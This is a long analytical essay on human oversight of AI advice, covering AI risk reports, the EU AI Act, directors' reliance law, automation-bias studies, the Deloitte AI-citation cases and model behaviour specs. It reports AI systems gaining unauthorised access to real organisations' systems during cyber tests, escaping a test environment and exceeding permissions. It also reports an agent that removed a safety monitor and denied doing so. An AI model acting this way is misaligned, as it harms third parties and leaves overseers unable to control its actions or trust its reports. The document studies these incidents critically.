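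Reading a random sample is a poor way to find rare events. In July, Anthropic discovered that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of test runs with unintended internet access at 141,006. If each incident occurred in a single run, someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three incidents.

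But Anthropic already had these records and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, began searching them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Mowshowitz therefore doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would notice a model behaving badly. Similarly, Anthropic's February risk report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a model could have checked every sentence of the report, found it accurate, and still missed the gap. Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low, rather than very low as it originally said.

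### A 24-minute review by Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models that the section assesses. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Mythos 5 began it by acknowledging the conflict of interest.

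Mythos 5 called the draft candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked in. Its third criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about its alignment. The model thought the company could have described the incident in general terms.

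The last criticism is especially valuable because no outside reader could have made it. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway. A fast reviewer is less useful if people have no time to act on its findings before the deadline.

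The model's three sensible criticisms also do not show that it would have reported a serious fault of its own. It relied on records that Anthropic's staff had chosen to keep, and it might not recognise a fault that its training had taught it to regard as normal. An employee with the same access could have made all three points, but would have taken far longer to read that much material.

### New tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

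In the July incident, OpenAI's models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

This is a striking improvement, but the comparison leaves some questions open. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without the safeguards used in its public products, but does not say in that passage whether Astra did too. If Astra had those safeguards, they could account for part of the difference. OpenAI also does not explain there whether people or models decided when an attempt had gone too far. The number of attempts matters too, because a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

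OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 22 September, nineteen days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated versions of some alignment tests to the system card. Publishing the updated results is good practice, but the people who approved the release had to decide without them.

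Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company plans to detect dangerous levels of capability in its models. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before a broad release. For Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, Google DeepMind used expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to identify ways people could misuse the model to build weapons. It described its estimates of the harm as highly uncertain.

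A developer can name its approval body without telling outsiders which parts of the evidence a model produced. The body's members also need to know this, because ten favourable test results provide less assurance if the same model graded all ten.

### Outside reviewers and fixed thresholds

Developers have a strong case for using their own models for searching and routine grading, where often nobody would otherwise read the material. Critics mostly object that so few independent people check the result. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called for third-party evaluators "with real authority", including some with access to classified information about biological threats. He praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail, but argued that transparency cannot replace oversight.

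METR's later reviews show what outside reviewers can add and how much that depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot check whether a judge model scored the transcripts correctly.

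METR had extensive non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 between those dates, so the finding came too late to affect the release decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so for this one.

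The disagreement came up again days later with Mythos 5.2. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's decision that the new model did not cross the automated-research threshold. He accepted its decision on biological weapons, but complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. He wanted Anthropic to state what higher score would have crossed the biological threshold. If a developer published such a number before testing, outsiders could at least see when its staff had overruled the result.

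## Human oversight in law and in practice

AI developers mostly write their own rules about who reviews and approves a new model. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. That duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it does not cover most of the advice managers ask an assistant for. Older laws on workplace safety and company directors already cover some of that advice. These laws cannot guarantee that the person who signs a document has checked it.

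### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a supermarket buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

A provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

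- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The item on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, so the legislators clearly had advisers in mind. But the duty is only to help people "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. They question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness. Skitka's flight experiment supports them, since knowing the aid was fallible did little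 to protect the students.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

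The list does not mention time, although "support" could include it. A manager who receives 200 ranked applications on a Friday afternoon may have the competence, training and authority to overrule the ranking, but not the time to read the applications properly.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act goes further and generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because the two-person crews that Skitka and colleagues studied worked together and did no better than people working alone.

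A provider or deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). The organisation is liable for the fine, not the employee assigned to oversee the system.

### The new dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The rules were delayed because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready, according to the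 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The Omnibus also softened the "AI literacy" duty, which covers all AI systems, including a chatbot that drafts risk assessments. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

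### Which advice counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

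| Use of an AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a job | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Recommending whom to promote or dismiss | Yes | Annex III covers decisions about workers |
| Monitoring water pressure to keep a public supply safe | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Drafting a risk assessment for a carton sealer | Usually not | The use is not listed, and the assistant is not part of the machine |
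| Comparing two strategies for a board | No | The use is not listed |

The classification therefore depends on the area and the intended use, not on the stakes of a particular decision. The law puts more conditions on software that shortlists job applicants than on software that helps with a risk assessment, even though a bad assessment could lead to an operator losing a hand. This difference makes some sense because separate laws already govern machinery and workplace safety, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

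The carton sealer becomes a harder case if its manufacturer builds an assistant into the control panel. Article 6 as amended, printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance from the definition of a safety component, but the next paragraph re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that explains how to change the display language is clearly excluded, but one that explains how to clear a jam could injure somebody by failing to mention the compressed air, so the manufacturer could not safely assume that the exclusion covers it. The assistant would be high-risk only if the machine also needed an independent assessment. The Omnibus also amends the EU's machinery regulation, so the manufacturer would have to read that as well as the AI Act.

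General-purpose assistants raise another difficulty, because classification starts from the purpose that the provider specifies. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, three months after the deadline in the Act. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* reports that providers cannot escape the high-risk class with disclaimers or a narrow description. Customers can also become providers. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the design duties of that role. A personnel manager who sets up the office assistant to score applicants may make the company a provider without knowing it.

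### An exemption for preparatory work

A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four cases where this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does a preparatory task for an assessment.

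Using an AI to improve completed work is similar to a review in which a person makes the judgement before the AI contributes. For example, a recruiter who assesses forty applicants and then asks an AI to tidy the wording has already made the judgements.

The exemption for preparatory tasks is riskier, because a first draft can be called preparatory even if it determines most of what the reviewer sees. The Commission's draft guidelines seem to account for this. Freshfields, a law firm, reads them as exempting only components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. Software that scores the forty applicants before the recruiter opens a file would fail that test. It would probably also count as profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, which the Act always treats as high-risk for uses on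 the list.

### The employer's duty to assess risks

A factory manager whose AI assistant is not high-risk still has to comply with safety law. An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to assess the risks to their workers and consult them about safety. Under the directive, employers remain responsible even when they hire competent outside experts, so they surely remain responsible when they rely on an AI assistant.

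Britain's equivalent, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and employers with five or more staff must write down the significant findings. The test concerns what the assessment covers, whoever drafts it, so an employer may start from an AI draft if the finished document suits the workplace.

HSE applied the same principle to paper risk assessments long before chatbots. It warns employers who use its samples that copying one and adding the company's name will not satisfy the law. An inspector can often recognise a copied sample because it mentions something the firm does not have, such as a warehouse. An assistant can fill in the correct warehouse details, the model of the carton sealer and a believable rating for each hazard, which makes a generic assessment look specific to the firm. The inspector would then have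 to ask the operators whether anyone had spoken to them. Talking to the operators is also the best way to find out about the magnet.

Under HSE's published approach to AI, employers should assess any use of AI that affects health and safety. If factory operators ask an AI assistant how to clear jams, their employer should therefore assess the assistant's advice as well as the machine.

### Whether directors can rely on software

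Under section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information or opinions from its officers, employees or board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on anyone else they reasonably believe to be expert in the matter, if the company chose that person with reasonable care.

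A language model fits this wording badly because it is not an officer, an employee or a legal person. A consulting firm qualifies because a company is a legal person, and a client can also sue it. The best argument for including language models is that directors already rely on accounts calculated by software, which nobody doubts are company records. But accounts record what happened in the business, whereas a chatbot's recommendation is an opinion, and saving it in the company's files does not obviously make it a record.

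In practice the protection will usually depend on a human intermediary. If the finance director prepares a board paper with an assistant's help, checks it and presents it, the board is relying on the finance director. If the directors know that nobody has read the paper closely, they will find it harder to claim good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court made a similar point in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), holding that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". The board in that case had agreed to sell the company after a twenty-minute talk by its chief executive.

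In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways to defeat the defence. A claimant can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, that the subject was outside the expert's competence, or that the problem was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. A director who asks a chatbot about a merger just before the meeting would have trouble rebutting several of these arguments.

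A director who loses the protection may still win the case, because a claimant would usually have to prove gross negligence and many company charters shield directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. The statute matters more as a description of reasonable reliance, which requires that somebody chose the adviser carefully, knew what the adviser was competent to do, and paid attention to the advice.

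### Whether being accountable makes people check

All these laws assume that people take more care over decisions they have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this assumption in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors from automation bias than participants who did not expect to account for anything.

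This result is encouraging because accountability reduced omission errors as well as commission errors, which training had failed to do. Skitka and colleagues traced the omissions to lapses in vigilance, and people who expect to be questioned have a reason to keep watching the gauges. It is less clear whether accountability would help someone think of a hazard that no gauge displays.

What people are accountable for can also affect how carefully they check an AI assistant's advice. A production manager whose bonus depends on restarting the line by noon is accountable for speed, and so may check it less carefully.

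Professionals responded differently in an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), where telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more often and made fewer errors. This second finding is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel responsible and check more. Still, the experiment suggests that a new signature box will do little for experienced staff who already sign dozens of forms a week.

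Timing may partly explain why some signatures are useful and others are empty. In a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability produces self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend their position. By this standard, the worst time to ask for a signature is when the draft is finished. West Midlands Police wrote their report on Maccabi's fans after the advisory group had accepted their recommendation, so they already had a position to defend.

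### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He therefore argues that the policies do harm, by making faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

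Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The AI Act requires less. Article 26 specifies the qualities an overseer needs but does not require the deployer to show that its overseers catch errors.

The British government reached a similar conclusion. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), which grew out of the launch of an AI tool for civil servants, warns that a "human in the loop" may lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge an AI's output. In one hypothetical example, a hiring manager named Sarah must check an AI's scores before shortlisting applicants. Each score comes with a plausible reason, so she changes none of them. She trusts that her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool, but her employer assumes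 she is checking it.

The toolkit also states that when judges overrode an algorithm's advice on bail, 90% of the overrides introduced more bias. This appears to misstate a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who reported that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The difference matters because the other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

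The best reply to Green is that oversight can work when the overseer knows something the system does not, which is common in a workplace. A supervisor who has watched the carton sealer run all week has the kind of private information that the successful judges used. A manager at head office who has only the AI's draft lacks that information and could expect to do no better than the other 90% of judges. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that oversight works. That claim is too strong, given these judges and the participants in Skitka's experiment. The evidence does support Green's demand that an organisation find out whether its own reviewers are any good.

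Oversight also takes time. In *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation*, de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos (2026) surveyed ten project managers at a large software organisation that already used language models routinely. The managers reported uneven gains in productivity, more work reviewing and validating what the models produced, and less visibility into how tasks were done. The researchers had planned to interview the managers, whom an oversight policy would expect to read every draft carefully, but had to send a questionnaire instead because they were too busy to talk. Ten volunteers from one organisation cannot represent managers in general.

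### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an accident involving an automated system despite having had little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator can absorb blame in the same way, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts concentrated on mistakes by the operators or pilots.

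Meta's and Amazon's explanations of their incidents fit the pattern, since both companies pointed to the employee who had followed the advice.

However, blame does not always stop at the nearest person. In Birmingham the chief constable was blamed, and in the Krafton case the chief executive and the company itself were. This may be because both cases ended up before people with the power to demand documents. A manager who chose the tool and then leads the internal inquiry has less reason to look higher up.

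It is sometimes fair to blame the person closest to the error. Someone who pastes an unchecked answer into a report, despite having time to check it and a colleague to call, has made a real mistake. Elish's argument applies when a person has the duty to catch errors but not the means. A fair inquiry would establish what the reviewer could see, how long they had, whether they could refuse to sign, and what had happened to the last person who refused.

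### Two reports by Deloitte

Human oversight becomes more complicated when an organisation buys advice that a firm has prepared using AI. The consultancy Deloitte has faced this problem in Australia and New Zealand.

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and cited academic papers that do not exist. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when he saw a reference to a book that he knew his colleague had not written. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a fee of about A$440,000, according to a News Wire (2026) article labelled as AI-written. The partner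 responsible has reportedly left the firm, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026).

Deloitte therefore answered only partly for the report, refunding about 22% of the fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. If so, they did not depend on the false references, and it is unclear what purpose those references served. Readers take a citation as a sign that somebody has consulted the source, but nobody could have consulted these sources because they did not exist.

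The second report concerned the staff of Wellington City Council and cost NZ$435,000. In November 2025 Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. According to RNZ (2025), Deloitte based this figure on the number of full-time employees per thousand households. In September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, told a radio station that AI had written "large chunks" of the report. *Mayor* (Wong, 2026) points out that he did not identify them. Deloitte has not confirmed his claim.

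The errors are better documented than the role of AI. A council paper found that Deloitte had overstated the staffing bill by $21.5 million by costing every employee at a full-time salary, and had assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job. Deloitte had also counted some jobs twice when tallying current employees and vacant posts, and had used three-year-old figures from a taxpayers' lobby group. The council called the assumptions behind the figure of 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, before testing the remaining assumptions.

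A human analyst could have made every one of these mistakes, and nobody has found an invented source in the Wellington report. The correction so far removes 46 posts, or 14% of the total, so the council might still conclude that it has too many staff. But it might not, because the comparison with other councils also has problems. The Public Service Association, a trade union, objected that it ignored services that Wellington provides and many other councils do not, such as social housing. The council's own managers could have quickly supplied this organisational context.

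Deloitte stood by the report. A spokesperson said the firm used "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" and that a human had to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions. The firm was satisfied the conclusions reflected the work performed and its professional judgement.

In this answer, Deloitte accepts responsibility for the conclusions and does not blame the software, but it does not explain how the errors got past the person who signed. Comparing the headcount with the payroll of the council, which was the client, would have exposed the double counting. Either nobody made this comparison or somebody made it and missed the difference, and knowing that a human signed off does not help determine which.

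The council is also accountable. On the day he released the report, its chief executive, Matt Prosser, called it a "diagnostic snapshot" and said the council's job was to test Deloitte's views, according to Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025). This was sensible, but the council published the figure of 330 before testing it, and people were soon quoting it in public arguments about the council's size. According to the union's statement, PSA (2025), the report's fine print warned that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. If the council had dismissed people because of that number, it would have had to justify the dismissals as their employer, and the fine print would have protected Deloitte more than the council.

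A client can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the consultant to disclose which parts AI drafted, name who checked each important figure, and repay an agreed share of the fee for serious errors. The list of checked figures is the most valuable of the three. With disclosure alone, Wellington's councillors would have had reason to be suspicious but would not have known to compare the headcount with the payroll.

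### What to put in a sign-off record

Most sign-off records consist of a name, a date and the word "approved". A more useful one lets a stranger see how the decision owner reached the decision. For the carton sealer it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The question asked | "What could move the sealing head while a hand is inside?" The manager put this to the assistant after the team had finished its own list. |
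| The AI's part | It suggested trapped compressed air, which the team had missed, and drafted the action plan. It did not rate the likelihood. |
| What was checked, and by whom | The maintenance fitter tested the guard switch and measured the air pressure. The safety representative asked the day-shift operators how they clear jams, and two described the magnet. Nobody has asked the night shift. |
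| Dissent | The fitter wants the machine to stay off until a switch arrives that an ordinary magnet cannot defeat. |
| The decision owner's reasons | Restart on the day shift only, with the old card and a lower target, because operators used the magnet to keep up with the jams. Review when the new switch is in place. |

The exact wording of the question matters because a reader who sees "Confirm that the sealer is safe to restart" will know to give the answer less weight. The conversation also shows what nobody asked, which is another reason not to follow Krafton's chief executive in deleting it.

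The entry on checks should include what nobody has checked, as the line about the night shift does, so that the next person knows what still needs checking. A manager may worry about how that line would look in court after an accident, but a clean record that turned out to be false would look much worse. The names matter because an assistant can write this record too, including a convincing account of tests that never took place. If the record names the fitter, an investigator can ask him or her what the gauge read.

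Dissent needs its own entry because summaries tend to omit it. The fitter's objection may be wrong, and the manager can overrule it but must then write down why. If the new switch never arrives, the objection is also a reminder that the restart was supposed to be temporary.

The reasons have to be the decision owner's own. An assistant could write three fluent paragraphs for restarting the machine or for keeping it off, but they would not show what persuaded the manager. Two plain sentences from the manager are better, and a manager who cannot write them is probably not ready to sign.

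A team should open the record before it consults the assistant. This preserves the team's own list, and people think more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves. The team should also keep the record for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs. Nine months passed between the release of Wellington's staffing report and the council paper that set out the report's errors.

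If a rule required five entries for every email, people would soon fill them with copied text. The full record is worth completing when a decision could injure someone, lead to job losses or commit the organisation to something it cannot easily undo. For a routine document, a line naming the person who checked it and the source they used may be enough.

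## How an advising assistant is meant to behave

A manager can fill in a sign-off record more easily if the assistant's reply separates facts from guesses and lists what still needs checking. In published documents, OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to give advice in roughly this way. In tests, the models often fall short, and their performance depends heavily on how the request is worded.

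### Two sets of published rules

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover.

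OpenAI's Model Spec ranks every instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Nothing in a conversation can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Developers, such as businesses that build products on the model, can change rules at the next level, and users can change those at the level after that. The weakest rules, called guidelines, give way whenever the context makes it obvious that they should. For example, in the previous autumn's version (OpenAI, 2025), a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

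These ranks are useful to an employer. A factory that builds its own safety assistant on a GPT model can instruct it never to describe a machine as safe to restart, and a machine operator in a hurry should not be able to override that instruction.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 explains the company's reasons at length and relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. One of its tests is what a conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as principles and rules of action and the constitution as a document about character and virtue, and says the gap between them has widened since October. On giving advice, though, the two companies ask for much the same behaviour.

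### Stating uncertainty and asking for missing facts

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to admit when it does not know. In an earlier update, made in August and listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A manager who asks "since the ventilation passed its test, what else do we need?" may be relying on such a premise.

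The rules on asking questions mostly concern unclear requests. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI warns of a model that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop". Anthropic tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when there is real ambiguity. In October OpenAI added that a model must distinguish what the user said from what the model has inferred.

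A request for safety advice can be clear and still leave out the most important fact. For example, an assistant can write a checklist for a laboratory without knowing why the laboratory closed. A passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes comes closer to addressing this problem by telling GPT to look beyond what the user seems to want at that moment and to allow for facts or consequences that might change the user's mind.

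### Disagreeing and leaving the decision with people

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid flattery. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user can ask GPT to argue for one side, but the model should not take a side just to tell the user what they want to hear.

Both companies also want the model to leave the decision to the user after it has disagreed. Anthropic tells Claude to say when a course of action seems mistaken and then respect the person's decision. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user may later regret sending. GPT can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its guess about the user's later feelings as the user's decision.

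日本時事新聞 gives the example of a user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Under the Spec, GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little, because placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The cake example is fairly easy because the person who wants to break the rule is the one who made it. A harder case would be a factory where a safety manager has told the assistant that the carton sealer must stay off until a fitter has inspected it, and a shift supervisor asks at two in the morning how to restart it. The assistant should say who set the condition and tell the supervisor to contact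 that person, which it can do only if the factory has told it who is responsible for the decision. Asking the supervisor whether this is a deliberate exception would be a mistake, because the supervisor has no authority to make one.

### Help that people would want on reflection

Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. OpenAI turns a similar idea into a procedure. When a request conflicts with the user's goal of learning a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and offer either to do the task or to work on it together. It must not answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture.

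An employee and their employer may want different things from an AI assistant. A busy engineer might happily give it every risk assessment, while the company needs somebody who can still do one when the assistant is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement on one occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the tool replace one's own judgement. People who become overdependent can lose the skills they need to notice overreliance. An employer that wants to keep those skills has to say so, for example by having each engineer do one assessment in five without AI.

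OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that a week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Organisations therefore need measurements of models' actual behaviour as well as rules for it.

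### Warnings about cause and effect

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models still warn about weak evidence when a manager wants practical advice. Okumura wrote six cases about AI in business where two things occurred together but the data could not show that one caused the other. In one case, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

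Okumura gave four models each case in two versions, ten times each. One version was a request for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". The other was a practical request for advice on what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Another run of a model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as another change made at the same time. In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical requests and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

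| Model | Cautious answers to the academic request | To the practical request | To the practical request, after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Caution also varied with the wording of the practical requests. Of the models' 35 cautious answers to these requests, 34 were for a single case, in which the manager asked "How should we judge this?" The requests in the other five cases were for help with proposing or explaining a course of action, and only one of those 200 answers was cautious. Krafton's chief executive made a similar change in wording when he went from asking ChatGPT whether the company could cancel the payment to asking what to do if negotiations failed. However, Okumura noticed this pattern only after seeing the results,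 and because only one case had an open question, its subject rather than its wording could explain the caution.

The large drop between the first two columns is partly a product of the design. The academic request and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, so in those conditions the models were asked for what Okumura was measuring. Some practical answers may also have hit the length limit before reaching their caveats. The experiment still establishes that managers who ask for a proposal without mentioning causation will probably get no specific warning about it.

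Users may well get a vague warning. An answer scored 1 if it contained only a superficial reservation, such as "please consider carefully". Sonnet's average score of 1.03 implies that between 32 and 42 of its 50 incautious answers included such a reservation. A reader could easily take that for caution, although it gives no hint of what to check.

The scores have two further weaknesses. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models under test. Okumura agreed with it on 90% of 50 answers, but all 50 were Opus's own practical answers. Every case also called for caution, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would include some cases with good evidence, such as a well-run randomised trial, and mark models down for doubting it.

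### Measuring guesses, overreliance and flattery

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how honestly a model handles uncertainty. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first responds "I don't know" to 15 and guesses wrong on five, while the second guesses wrong on all 20. The first therefore guesses on 25% of the questions it cannot answer, and the second on 100%. A buyer needs to know both accuracy and this guessing rate, because a third assistant that answered 95 correctly and guessed wrong on the other five would also have a guessing rate of 100%, but would give no more false answers than the first.

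Testing a model by itself cannot measure overreliance, which depends on how users respond to its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as behaviour, such as adopting a wrong answer, rather than as a feeling of trust, so measuring it requires giving users some wrong advice. Suppose an assistant gives a manager 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the manager accepts those 80 and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Most of the manager's decisions are good, but the manager has accepted 75% of the bad advice, and a user satisfaction survey would not reveal this.

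Another approach is to count real incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025, and counted a report only if all three classified it as involving overreliance. The number of cases rose as AI spread, but it would probably have risen even if people had become no more careless, because there was more AI to rely on. The database also includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. A risk assessment that omits a hazard will not appear in it before the hazard hurts someone, and may not appear afterwards.

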